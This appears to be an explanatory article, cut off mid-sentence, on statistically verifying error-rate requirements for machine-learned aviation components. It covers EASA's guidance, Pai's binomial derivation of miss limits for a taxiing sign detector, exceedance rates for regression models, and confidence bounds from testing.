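# Statistical verification of safety requirements for machine-learned components, and the checking of its assumptions

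## Why a learned component is given an error rate to meet

Statistical verification of a machine-learned component uses test results to show that the component errs no more often than a stated limit. It is needed when a regulator must approve equipment that contains a trained model, such as a neural network that finds runway signs in camera images. Nobody expects such a network to be right about every image, so the regulator wants to know how often it will be wrong in service and what the manufacturer bases its estimate on. Most worked examples for learned components come from civil aviation, which has long quantified the risk of equipment failure.

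A *learned component* is the hardware and software that run one or more trained models and the processing before and after them. An airborne sign detector, for instance, has code that prepares the video, a network, and code that decides from several consecutive images whether a sign is there. The regulator's limit applies to the whole component. The network may err far more often on single images than the component errs on signs.

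### Failure conditions and their limits

Aviation safety engineers first list the aircraft's *failure conditions*, which are states of the whole system that can harm people and that result from one or more failures or errors. Examples are a warning that stays silent when the crew needs it and a warning that sounds for no reason. The engineers then grade each condition by its worst credible effect. The grade determines the condition's *safety objective*, which is its highest acceptable average probability per flight, per flight hour or per demand.

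*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses an aircraft emergency braking system as its example and the mildest graded class, "minor". A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins, causes the passengers some discomfort or gives the crew a little more work. Its limit is $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. The limits tighten quickly as the harm grows. The usual scale for large aeroplanes is as follows.

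| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more crew work | $10^{-3}$ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A |

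The figure of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about one in ten of them, which gave a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all system causes together. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the rate equally among them, which left $10^{-9}$ for each. One event in $10^9$ hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so the entire fleet of one aircraft type should be able to reach retirement without such a failure.

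### Rigour for software, probabilities for hardware

The last column of the table gives the *development assurance level*, which also follows from severity but contains no probability. It sets how rigorous the development process must be: how thoroughly the developer must review the requirements, how much of the code the tests must exercise, and how many of the checks need a second, independent person.

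Aviation sets failure probabilities for hardware and development-process requirements for software. Pai explains that manufacturers have broken down and verified safety objectives only for hardware. The guidelines for software leave out failure probabilities by design and concentrate on finding and correcting development errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the same division in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Only hardware is treated as failing at random, and nobody quantifies the reliability of software as such. The regulator considers the risk of a remaining software error low enough if the developer has followed a recognised process.

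Hardware wears out and breaks, and identical units break at different times, so engineers can count failures and compute a rate. A program does not wear out, so any error in it was present at delivery, exists in every copy, and recurs whenever the same input does. Two computers running the same faulty program will fail together, which is why engineers deal with such errors through system architecture and common-cause analysis.

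The arrangement depends on a process that leaves few errors behind and removes the ones that are found. Training a neural network is not such a process, because developers accept from the start that some inputs will produce wrong outputs. They cannot list those inputs, and they cannot correct one error by editing a line of code, since retraining may fix the output for one image and spoil it for another. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report from the literature that developers have still fitted machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C for selected uses, such as runway sign classification. Christensen and colleagues consider the standard methods insufficient above that level.

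Their own work shows one way to avoid error rates. They compress the tables of a simplified collision-avoidance system into a neural network, then compare the network with the original table at every grid point. The networks they recommend reproduce at least 97% of the entries, and a small extra table stores the right answer for the rest. The combination is therefore correct at every grid point, though the comparison does not directly test inputs between the points. The method needs a list of inputs short enough to check in full and a known right answer for each, and a camera provides neither. A one-megapixel greyscale image can take more than $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$ different values, and the only general way to find out how well a detector performs on such inputs is to test a sample and estimate from the results.

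### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

Most models that manufacturers propose for aircraft stop learning before they enter service. Such a model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same image, whether right or wrong. It therefore seems odd to estimate its probability of failure.

The randomness lies in the inputs. Write $f$ for the model, $\Pr_X(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ occurs in use, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ for a marker that equals 1 when the model's output for $x$ is wrong and 0 when it is right. Pai defines the failure probability as the sum

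$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr_X(x).$$

The error rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong, or an integral if the inputs are continuous. It equals the share of wrong outputs in an endless run of inputs that arrive with those probabilities.

Suppose that a sign detector at one airport receives only four different images: one in clear daylight (90% of its inputs), one in rain (7%), one against a low sun (2%) and one through a frosted lens (1%). It always finds the sign in the first two and always misses it in the others, so its failure probability is $0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03$. At another airport, the low-sun image makes up 10% of the inputs and the clear one 82%. The same model's failure probability there is $0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11$, nearly four times as high.

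The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and how it is used, and has to be accompanied by two descriptions of use. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the component is specified to work, for example daylight, visibility above some distance and taxiing speeds up to 30 knots. The *operational profile* is the probability of each kind of input in real use. Both airports in the example can lie inside the same domain and still have different profiles, so tests that cover every condition in the domain may still give the wrong failure probability if they include too much of one condition and too little of another.

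The meaning of an error rate also depends on what one counts. A *demand* is one occasion on which the component must do its job, such as one encounter with a sign. The encounter may last several seconds and span a dozen images or more, and a few misses among them need not matter if the component still reports the sign in time. The *per-image miss probability* is the probability that the model fails to detect an object present in a single image. Safety objectives are stated per demand, flight or hour, whereas machine-learning tests usually count images, and much of the technical difficulty is in converting per-image results into rates for those larger units.

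Two assumptions, independence and stationarity, simplify this step. Independence means that one error does not change the probability of another. Stationarity means that the probabilities of inputs and errors do not change over time.

Pai's sum is known in machine-learning theory as the *generalisation error*, a model's expected loss on inputs drawn from the real distribution. If the loss is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, the expected loss equals the probability of a wrong answer. Pai proves this equality for models that choose between two classes. The sum therefore also lets a safety argument use existing theory about generalisation, at least where the loss function counts the errors that matter for safety.

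The definition does not settle whether the error rate belongs in a safety analysis. Engineers commonly compute the probability of a failure condition with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways smaller failures combine into the large one. Pai concedes that recommended practice allows only hardware failures, with their failure rates, as the tree's basic events. He adds the learned component's "insufficient performance" as another, arguing that the arithmetic works for any event with a probability. That seems right about the arithmetic, but the same reasoning would give a failure probability to conventional software, which also fails on some fixed set of inputs, and aviation has chosen for decades not to use one. A trained model differs mainly in that its developers know in advance that it will fail on some inputs, and can often observe enough errors in testing to measure how often such inputs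 occur.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's general aim in Issue 02 is that a system with a learned component should carry no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. It keeps a modified version of the old scheme's process requirements, called learning assurance, with objectives for data, training and verification, and adds numerical targets. Pai expects the same combination to become mandatory, with both an assurance level and a safety objective for each learned component.

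The numerical provisions are "anticipated means of compliance", the ways EASA expects applicants to meet its objectives. Applicants should list the ways the component can fail and choose metrics that are informative about its actual reliability. Under the central provision, MOC-SA-01-7, these metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode when the safety assessment has to be quantitative. An accuracy score alone does not provide these estimates. A sign detector may reach 99% accuracy because thousands of its test images are easy ones with no sign in them, so the score does not show how often it misses a sign that is there.

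MOC-SA-01-8 deals with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error on the data used to build it and its error on new data. EASA asks applicants to assess how this gap affects the safety assessment and to set margins on the performance requirements accordingly. One method it suggests is measuring the error on the development data in a way that reflects the hazard, then adding the gap to estimate the error in operation. If a model misses 2% of the signs in its development data and the applicant can show that the gap is at most one percentage point, the applicant should use an error rate of 3% in the safety assessment.

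EASA also cautions that such errors are averages. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs overall, a rate that sounds acceptable for some purposes. If 2% of encounters happen at dusk and all the misses occur then, the detector misses half the signs at dusk, and the average understates the risk to a flight arriving at that time.

Issue 02 includes a worked procedure that combines these provisions. The applicant first describes the inputs and outputs of the model and of the processing around it, lists the failure modes, and picks metrics with provisional thresholds. The applicant then translates the metrics into failure probabilities, bounds the generalisation gap, and repeats the translation with the resulting margins. If the margins are unacceptably large, the applicant can constrain the training further to get a tighter bound, or change the system's architecture. Next, the applicant accounts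 for post-processing, which usually lowers the failure probability. The applicant then looks for regions of the operational design domain where errors cluster and finds remedies for them before writing the final safety requirements.

These numbers apply inside the operational design domain. For inputs outside it, EASA expects monitoring to detect the departure and another function to keep the operation safe. EASA also separates two sources of uncertainty. Noise in sensors and labels is *aleatory*, meaning that more data will not remove it, and a quantitative assessment must allow for it without compromising safety. Gaps in the training data are *epistemic*, meaning that they reflect missing knowledge. EASA leaves these gaps to learning assurance, so the risk from them is controlled through process rigour and is not included in the calculated probability.

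EASA acknowledges in footnote 13 of the paper that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. Pai makes the more specific complaint that the guidance does not explain how to derive a valid performance requirement from a given safety objective, which metrics the requirement may use or what values are admissible.

For now, the agency will accept only learned components that contain no items at assurance levels A or B, or at the corresponding levels for air traffic systems, and it does not allow the level of items within them to be reduced. Its reasons are that experience with the guidance is limited and that some of the hardest objectives lack means of compliance. Under the table above, this means that a learned component may not be able to cause anything worse than a major failure condition on its own. The objective of $10^{-9}$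 per hour, which no practicable amount of testing could demonstrate directly, therefore does not currently apply to learned components. It is disputed whether numbers of this kind suffice for approval, even at the lower levels.

### The rules in December 2026

None of this is binding law yet. The first formal proposal is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* announced a three-month consultation. According to AVweb, however, comments closed in March 2026, and on 10 September the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses. A second proposal will then adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

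EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, indicate that the proposal continues the approach of Issue 02. It initially limits how critical an AI system may be, bars learning during operation, and requires organisations to define measurable performance indicators and monitor them in service. The comments include no assurance levels or probabilities.

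The AI Act adds little time pressure. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI in product safety components to 2 August 2028, and for civil aviation the act relies mainly on the sector's own legislation (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

EASA has since proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities dates to 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The announcement set 12 August as the deadline for comments (EASA, 2026). Issue 02 covered systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Issue 03 extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Neither the conference paper nor the announcement mentions a change to the provisions on failure probabilities, margins or excluded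 assurance levels, but a short announcement might well omit one. An applicant who relies on MOC-SA-01-7 or MOC-SA-01-8 should therefore cite them from Issue 02 and check the proposed text for differences.

A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, has been writing the detailed industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with reports on supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*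 (2026), a paper on AI in safety-critical engineering, records the same status and target date as of 2 October 2026. Pai writes that parts of his method have already informed the committee's work. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer that wants to turn a safety objective into a limit on a network's errors has to take the method from research papers such as his.

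## From a system safety objective to a limit on model errors

Pai demonstrates his method on an aircraft emergency braking system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. He derives a limit for the neural network from the safety objective for the warning. The network may miss the sign in at most 10% of the images that show one. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had already assessed such a system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024) and, by Pai's account, arrived at a limit of 19%. Pai keeps their objectives and most of their design, but corrects their fault tree and replaces their probability calculation.

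### The system and the severity of its failures

A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead. Pre-processing code turns the video into images, and a deep convolutional network reports whether it has found a No Entry sign in each image. Post-processing code uses 12 consecutive reports to decide whether to confirm the sign. After a confirmation, the braking controller alerts the crew through the flight warning system. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai does not assess that function.

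Pai treats all three parts as one learned component. Dmitriev and colleagues had placed the confirmation step in the braking controller and treated only the network as the component. Pai's boundary fits the safety objective better, because the objective concerns missed signs and only the confirmation step gives one answer per sign.

The system protects against taxiing into a prohibited area, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway, or onto a road that crosses the taxiway. The pilot's lookout remains the main protection, and the alert helps a distracted pilot. Both studies therefore grade a lost or faulty alert as minor and limit it to $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.

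That grade is debatable. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues assign level D to a detector that only shows signs to the pilot and level C to one that triggers cockpit warnings or automatic braking. A detector that guides an aircraft without a pilot would need level B or A. By these criteria, the alert in the braking example looks more like level C, which normally has a limit of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. The two papers share three authors, so even closely related teams can grade similar warnings differently. Here the choice changes the objective by a factor of 100.

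### The fault tree

The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the alert, meaning either a false alert or no alert when the crew needs one. Dmitriev and colleagues listed only the false alert as a malfunction and treated the missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai objects that an alert can be missing while all the equipment is running normally, because the network has failed to detect the sign.

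The events below the top event are malfunctions of the flight warning system and of the braking controller. The controller can malfunction because the learned component gives it a wrong output, which Pai enters as the basic event "insufficient performance". He leaves out logic errors in the conventional software, as is recommended practice, and combines the remaining hardware failures into one event.

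The design has a single channel, so a failure of any element disables the whole alert. Pai considers this a conservative starting point. Each element is allowed only a small share of the total risk, and adding backups would let each one fail more often without raising that total.

Pai starts from the probability that Dmitriev and colleagues allocated to signs missed by the learned component, $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so he halves this figure to get an objective of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The assumptions also include an average flight of four hours, presumably to convert hourly limits into limits per flight, though Pai does not show that step. His first requirement is that the average probability of missing a sign be below $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. The division by two makes sense only if a taxi operation means one encounter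 with one sign. On that reading, the component may miss one sign in 5,000, and a crew may go without a needed alert on one flight in 2,500.

### Why 12 images

The number of images follows from how far away the camera can detect a sign and how long the aircraft needs to stop. Pai refers to the earlier paper for the derivation, but it is easy to reconstruct from the figures he lists. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second, and the system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres.

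This leaves the component about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to reach a decision. A network that processes ten images per second produces 12 reports in that time.

The component confirms the sign if at least 6 of the 12 reports are detections, in any order. Pai calls 6 the *confirmation threshold*. The component therefore fails to confirm the sign with seven misses, whereas one that required all 12 detections would fail with a single miss.

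### The binomial calculation

Pai assumes that the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability $p$, and that a miss in one image does not affect the next. The number of misses $M$ among $n = 12$ images then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of losing the sign is

$$\Pr(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

$\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ of the 12 images are missed. Each such pattern has probability $p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$, because $i$ images are missed and the other $12-i$ are detected.

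At $p = 0.1$, the term for exactly seven misses is

$$792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Eight misses add about $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$, and larger numbers of misses add almost nothing. The total is $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$, or one lost sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the objective of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The probability reaches the objective at the break-even value, $p \approx 0.124$.

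In the paper's equations 3 and 4, the last exponent is misprinted as $n-1$. It should be $n-i$, as in equation 2. Pai evidently calculated with the correct formula, because with the misprinted exponent a miss probability of 0.124 would give $9 \times 10^{-5}$ and would not be the break-even value.

The permissible miss probability depends on the threshold. Solving the formula for the neighbouring thresholds gives these values:

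| Detections needed out of 12 | Break-even miss probability | Probability of losing the sign at $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 6 | 0.124 | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 7 | 0.083 | $5.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Pai works from a graph and gives a slightly higher candidate range for these three thresholds, from 0.087 to 0.177. He then selects a threshold of 6 and a limit of 0.1.

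He requires the network's true miss probability, over all the images it will process, to be at most 0.124, and the miss rate measured in testing to be at most 0.1. The difference of 0.024 allows for a test that happens to make the network look better than it is. How much protection this margin gives depends on the number of test images.

Another of his requirements is harder to interpret. It limits the "tolerable miss ratio", the share of missed images in a set of 12, to 0.187. Pai adds one standard deviation to the expected number of misses and divides by 12, giving $(1.2 + 1.04)/12$. If the limit applies to every set, it is too strict, since three misses already make a ratio of 0.25. A network that misses exactly 10% of images at random would break the limit in 11% of encounters and still confirm the sign in nearly all of them. If the limit applies to the average over many sets, it adds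 nothing, because the limit of 0.1 is already stricter.

Because of the voting rule, the per-image limit depends only weakly on the safety objective. If the regulator graded the alert as major and the component's objective became 100 times stricter, at $2 \times 10^{-6}$, the break-even miss probability at the same threshold would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.06. Losing a sign takes seven misses, so halving the probability of each miss from 0.124 to 0.062 divides the main term by about 90. This holds only if the misses are independent.

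### The earlier limit of 0.19

Dmitriev and colleagues required only five detections to confirm a sign and allowed the network to miss it in up to 19% of images. Pai reports that they used the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any number of events from their average number alone. It approximates the binomial distribution well when there are many trials and the event is rare in each. Neither condition holds for 12 images with a miss probability of almost one in five, and the Poisson distribution even assigns some probability to 13 misses in 12 images. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial distribution would be more precise. He finds their justification for the 19% limit and the five-detection threshold weak.

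With their values, the binomial formula gives a $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$ probability of losing a sign, twice the objective Pai uses. The lower threshold explains part of the difference between 0.19 and Pai's 0.124, since it alone raises the break-even value to 0.17.

The Poisson distribution does not obviously explain the rest. A miss probability of 0.19 gives an average of 2.28 misses in 12 images, for which the Poisson probability of eight or more misses is $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$. This is six times the binomial result, so modelling the number of misses directly as Poisson would have led to a stricter limit. The binomial result matches the objective of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ before it was divided between two signs. That may be a coincidence, but a manufacturer who reuses either limit should check which objective it corresponds to.

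### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

Pai concedes that the images in an encounter are not independent. They come from one video of one scene, so consecutive frames look almost the same. The network is deterministic and has no memory, so if it misses a sign in one frame, it may well miss it in the next.

He defends the binomial formula as a way to define the requirements, which he argues meet the safety objective by construction. Testers may not use the formula to verify that a real component fulfils those requirements. They have to check the component on realistic, correlated image sequences, and cannot put a measured miss rate of 0.1 into the formula and report the result as the component's failure probability.

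Pai also claims that the requirements describe a tolerable worst case. The network and the voting rule are deterministic, so the component always responds to a given image sequence in the same way. At best it detects the sign in every image, and at worst it misses the sign repeatedly until the vote rejects it. Random misses lie between these extremes. Pai derived limits that satisfy the objective when misses are random, so he concludes that a component with any systematic behaviour "up to the ideal" will also satisfy the objective if tests show that it meets the limits.

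The argument is sound for the requirement on whole encounters. The objective is to lose fewer than one sign in 5,000, so a component that does this meets it however its misses are distributed. The argument is less convincing for the limit on single images. Two networks can both miss 10% of images, with the first network's misses scattered over many encounters and most of the second's in a few. Pai's ordering from worst to ideal does not show that the second network loses as few signs as the first, so the claim needs testing on misses that are correlated within an encounter.

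### False alarms, wrong classes and robustness

Pai analyses a scenario in which a No Entry sign is always present and nothing else in view resembles one, so the network can only detect the sign or miss it. He acknowledges that excluding false alarms and confusion between types of sign makes his requirements more optimistic than they should be. He suggests extending the method with a multinomial model, which works like the binomial one but allows more than two outcomes per image.

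As a rough calculation, suppose that the network wrongly reports a sign in 10% of the images that contain none, and that these errors are independent. With a threshold of 6, the component would confirm a nonexistent sign in about one in 1,850 sets of 12 images. An hour of taxiing contains 3,000 separate 1.2-second periods, nearly all without a sign, so the crew would receive one or two false alerts per hour. With a threshold of 5, they would receive about 13. The lower threshold allows the network to miss more signs but requires it to make far fewer false detections, and a derivation based only on misses doesn't account for this tradeoff.

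Pai also assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and firmly mounted, that no data are lost or corrupted in transit, and that pre-processing does not distort the images. He therefore does not assess robustness, the network's ability to handle disturbed or abnormal inputs. Machine-learning researchers usually treat robustness separately from performance on ordinary new data. Pai would include both in the same error rate, because he thinks failures on abnormal inputs mostly show that the developers described the operational design domain inadequately.

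He proposes dividing the permitted 0.124 between the two causes. For example, if developers set aside 0.03 for failures on abnormal images, the network could miss the sign through ordinary errors in at most 0.094 of all images. He leaves open how to measure the share for abnormal images.

### Models that output a number

A sign detector is either right or wrong about an image, but a model that outputs a quantity, such as a predicted position, is always wrong by at least a small amount. Engineers must therefore first decide how large an error counts as a failure. Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi (2025), in *AI Safety*, connected the performance metrics of two-class models with their failure modes, as called for in EASA's provision MOC-SA-01-7. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a Turin master's thesis that Ranieri and Lecis co-advised, attempts the same for models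 that output numbers.

His metric is the *exceedance rate*, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{ExR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of tested outputs with } |\text{error}| > \tau}{\text{number of tested outputs}}.$$

The usual metrics average the size of the error, which can hide dangerous outputs. For example, a model that is always wrong by 0.1 nautical miles has the same average error as one that is exactly right 90% of the time and wrong by 1 nautical mile the other 10%. If the tolerance is 0.2 nautical miles, the first model's errors never exceed it, but the second's do 10% of the time.

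Dalla Corte interprets the exceedance rate as an empirical estimate of the model's failure probability. This is valid only if the test data are complete and representative, the reference values are accurate, and the relationship the model learned does not change over time. The tolerance must also be set so that exceeding it constitutes a failure.

Dalla Corte's example is a runway alignment system for helicopters, which he developed with the manufacturer Leonardo. A recurrent neural network, a type suited to time series, takes the last 12 seconds of flight data, at five samples per second, and predicts how far the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change in the next 10 seconds. The system uses the prediction to show the pilot a correction towards the runway centreline. Dalla Corte rates the severity of misleading guidance as major and that of a loss of guidance as minor.

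To set the tolerance, he looks first to existing regulations, then to comparable conventional equipment, and only then to engineering judgement agreed with the regulator. The navigation standard for this phase of flight allows an error of 0.3 nautical miles. The model can be wrong in latitude and longitude at once, so he divides by $\sqrt{2}$ and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles in each direction. This is 0.0033 degrees of latitude or, at 45 degrees north, 0.0047 degrees of longitude. He applies the smaller value to both.

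He then limits how often the model may exceed the tolerance:

| Worst effect of a misleading output | Limit over all test data | Limit in the critical groups |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% minus the generalisation margin | 15% |
| Major | 5% minus the generalisation margin | 7.5% |

The generalisation margin is the allowance EASA asks for to cover the generalisation gap. With a margin of one percentage point, a model whose failures have major effects may exceed the tolerance in at most 4% of its test outputs.

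The critical groups are conditions in which the model does particularly badly. Dalla Corte illustrates them with an image-based model and 7,284 validation images, grouped by light and visibility. The exceedance rate is 0.3% by day in clear air and 4.8% at night with visibility below one kilometre. The rate over all the images is about 0.8%, because only 96 of them come from the worst group. If a group exceeds its limit, the developers must improve the model or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

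These percentages do not follow from a safety objective. Dalla Corte describes them as ambitious for current models but achievable, and relies on monitoring, fallback functions and human oversight for the remaining protection. If the alignment model produces five outputs per second, an exceedance rate of 5% means 900 excessive errors per flight hour, whereas the objective for a major failure condition is one event in 100,000 hours.

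### From an exceedance rate to a probability per flight hour

Dalla Corte outlines a way to connect the two figures, which he presents as a direction for future work because it rests on strong assumptions. Let $p$ be the exceedance rate and $N$ the number of outputs per hour, which is 18,000 at five per second. He assumes that the errors in these $N$ outputs are independent and distinguishes three ways exceedances could cause a failure.

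If a single exceedance is enough to cause a failure, the probability of failure in an hour is $1 - (1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.05$ this is practically 1. Meeting an objective of $10^{-5}$ per hour would require an exceedance rate below one in a billion.

If the failure takes $k$ exceedances in a row, Dalla Corte gives the hourly probability as $(N/k)\,p^k$. This formula divides the hour into separate blocks of $k$ outputs and counts only blocks made up entirely of exceedances, so it omits runs that begin in the middle of one block and end in the next. Allowing a run to begin at any output gives approximately $N(1-p)\,p^k$. The results for an exceedance rate of 5% are as follows.

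| Length of the run | Dalla Corte's formula | Counting runs that begin anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 outputs (1 second) | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.3 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 10 outputs (2 seconds) | $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The formula understates the risk by a factor of about five in the first row and nearly ten in the second. The assumed length of the run matters far more, because the result changes by a factor of several million depending on whether the guidance is assumed to become dangerous after one second or two. The choice between them is an engineering judgement.

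In the remaining case, failure requires at least $m$ exceedances anywhere within a time window. The binomial sum that Pai uses for his 12 images also gives the probability of failure in one window. Dalla Corte multiplies this probability by $N$, as though a new window began with every output. Neighbouring windows share most of their outputs, so this counts the same cluster of errors several times and overstates the risk if errors are independent.

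Independence is even harder to defend here than for the sign detector. If the model makes a new prediction with every sample, two successive predictions share 59 of their 60 input samples. Dalla Corte lists correlation between consecutive errors among the system's uncertainties and recommends analysing it. He also doubts that probability targets written for random hardware failures suit learned components, and thinks regulators may need to set new ones.

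In his final step, he increases the hourly probability by a margin for poorer performance in service and compares the result with the target, but he gives no formula for the margin. It would be safer to add the margin to $p$ before the conversion, because a rise in the exceedance rate from 5% to 6% makes ten exceedances in a row about six times as likely.

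## Confidence bounds from independent tests

Pai allows a miss rate of 0.1 in testing and sets a limit of 0.124 on the true rate, which leaves a margin of 0.024. Standard calculations show how many test images such a margin requires. These calculations, like every figure in this section, assume that testers draw each case at random from the operational profile and that the outcomes are independent. Where real test data violate these assumptions, the calculated confidence is usually too high.

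### Bad components that pass and good ones that fail

Suppose testers show a network 100 images of signs and it misses 10. The measured miss rate is 0.1, but the true miss probability may be higher. A network with a true miss probability of 0.124 misses 10 images or fewer in 29% of such tests, and one with a probability of 0.15 does so in 10% of them.

Any pass-or-fail test may accept a bad component (the consumer's risk) or reject a good one (the producer's risk). Both risks depend on the component's true quality. If the rule is to accept a network whose measured miss rate is at most 0.1, the chances of passing are as follows.

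| True miss probability | Chance of passing with 100 images | Chance of passing with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 58% | 53% |
| 0.124 | 29% | 1% |

With 1,000 images, the rule quite reliably separates a network with a true rate of 0.08 from one with a true rate of 0.124. A network with a true rate of exactly 0.1 still fails almost half the time, and more images would not help, because that rate is the pass mark. A manufacturer who wants to pass reliably therefore needs a network that is clearly better than the test requires.

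### Tests without failures

The simplest confidence bound comes from a test in which nothing goes wrong. If a component fails each demand with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ independent demands without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the testers look for the failure probability at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

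The approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. After 300 demands without a failure, for example, the bound is 1%.

The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated use. If the true failure probability is above $p_U$, a clean run has less than a 5% chance of occurring, so testers who always use this rule will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular component meets the bound. That probability also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

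It takes 14,978 encounters without a lost sign to show with 95% confidence that the braking alert meets its objective of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per encounter. At 12 images per encounter, that is about 180,000 images. For 99% confidence, it takes about 23,000 such encounters.

The test often rejects components that meet the objective. A component that loses an average of one sign in 10,000 encounters has half the allowed failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a component would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the objective allows.

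### Tests with failures

When failures occur, testers can use the exact binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson. With $k$ failures in $n$ demands, the upper bound $p_U$ at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer, so the bound is the true failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time. With $k = 0$, the formula reduces to the one for a clean run. For the network that missed 10 images out of 100, the bound is 0.164, above the permitted 0.124.

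Allowing some failures makes a test longer but fairer to the manufacturer. The figures below are for the objective of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence. The last column shows how often a component twice as good as required would pass.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 57% |
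| 22 | 157,000 | 95% |

Keeping both risks at 5% for a component with this safety margin thus takes ten times as many encounters as the test without failures.

The testers have to choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan for 15,000 encounters without a failure, see one failure, and then extend the test to 23,700 encounters in total, hoping to see no more failures. A component exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, so the risk of accepting it rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

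Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair after a failure can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, so confidence in the repaired version has to come from running it for a long time. Likewise, when developers retrain a network on the signs it missed, the new network may miss signs that the old one found, so the old test results do not count towards the new network's bound.

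### How many images the network needs

Pai sizes the test of single images with Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability that a measured rate $\hat{R}$ differs from the true rate $R$ by more than a margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\left(|R - \hat{R}| > \varepsilon\right) \le \delta = 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Pai halves his margin of 0.024 for safety, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.012$, and sets $\delta = 0.001$. The result is 26,393 independent images.

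He picks $\delta$ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. The two numbers are largely unrelated, since $\delta$ is the chance that a test gives a misleading result and the objective is the chance that the component loses a sign. A regulator could reasonably ask for a different value of $\delta$.

Pai mentions that the normal approximation to the binomial distribution would need fewer images. Its formula is

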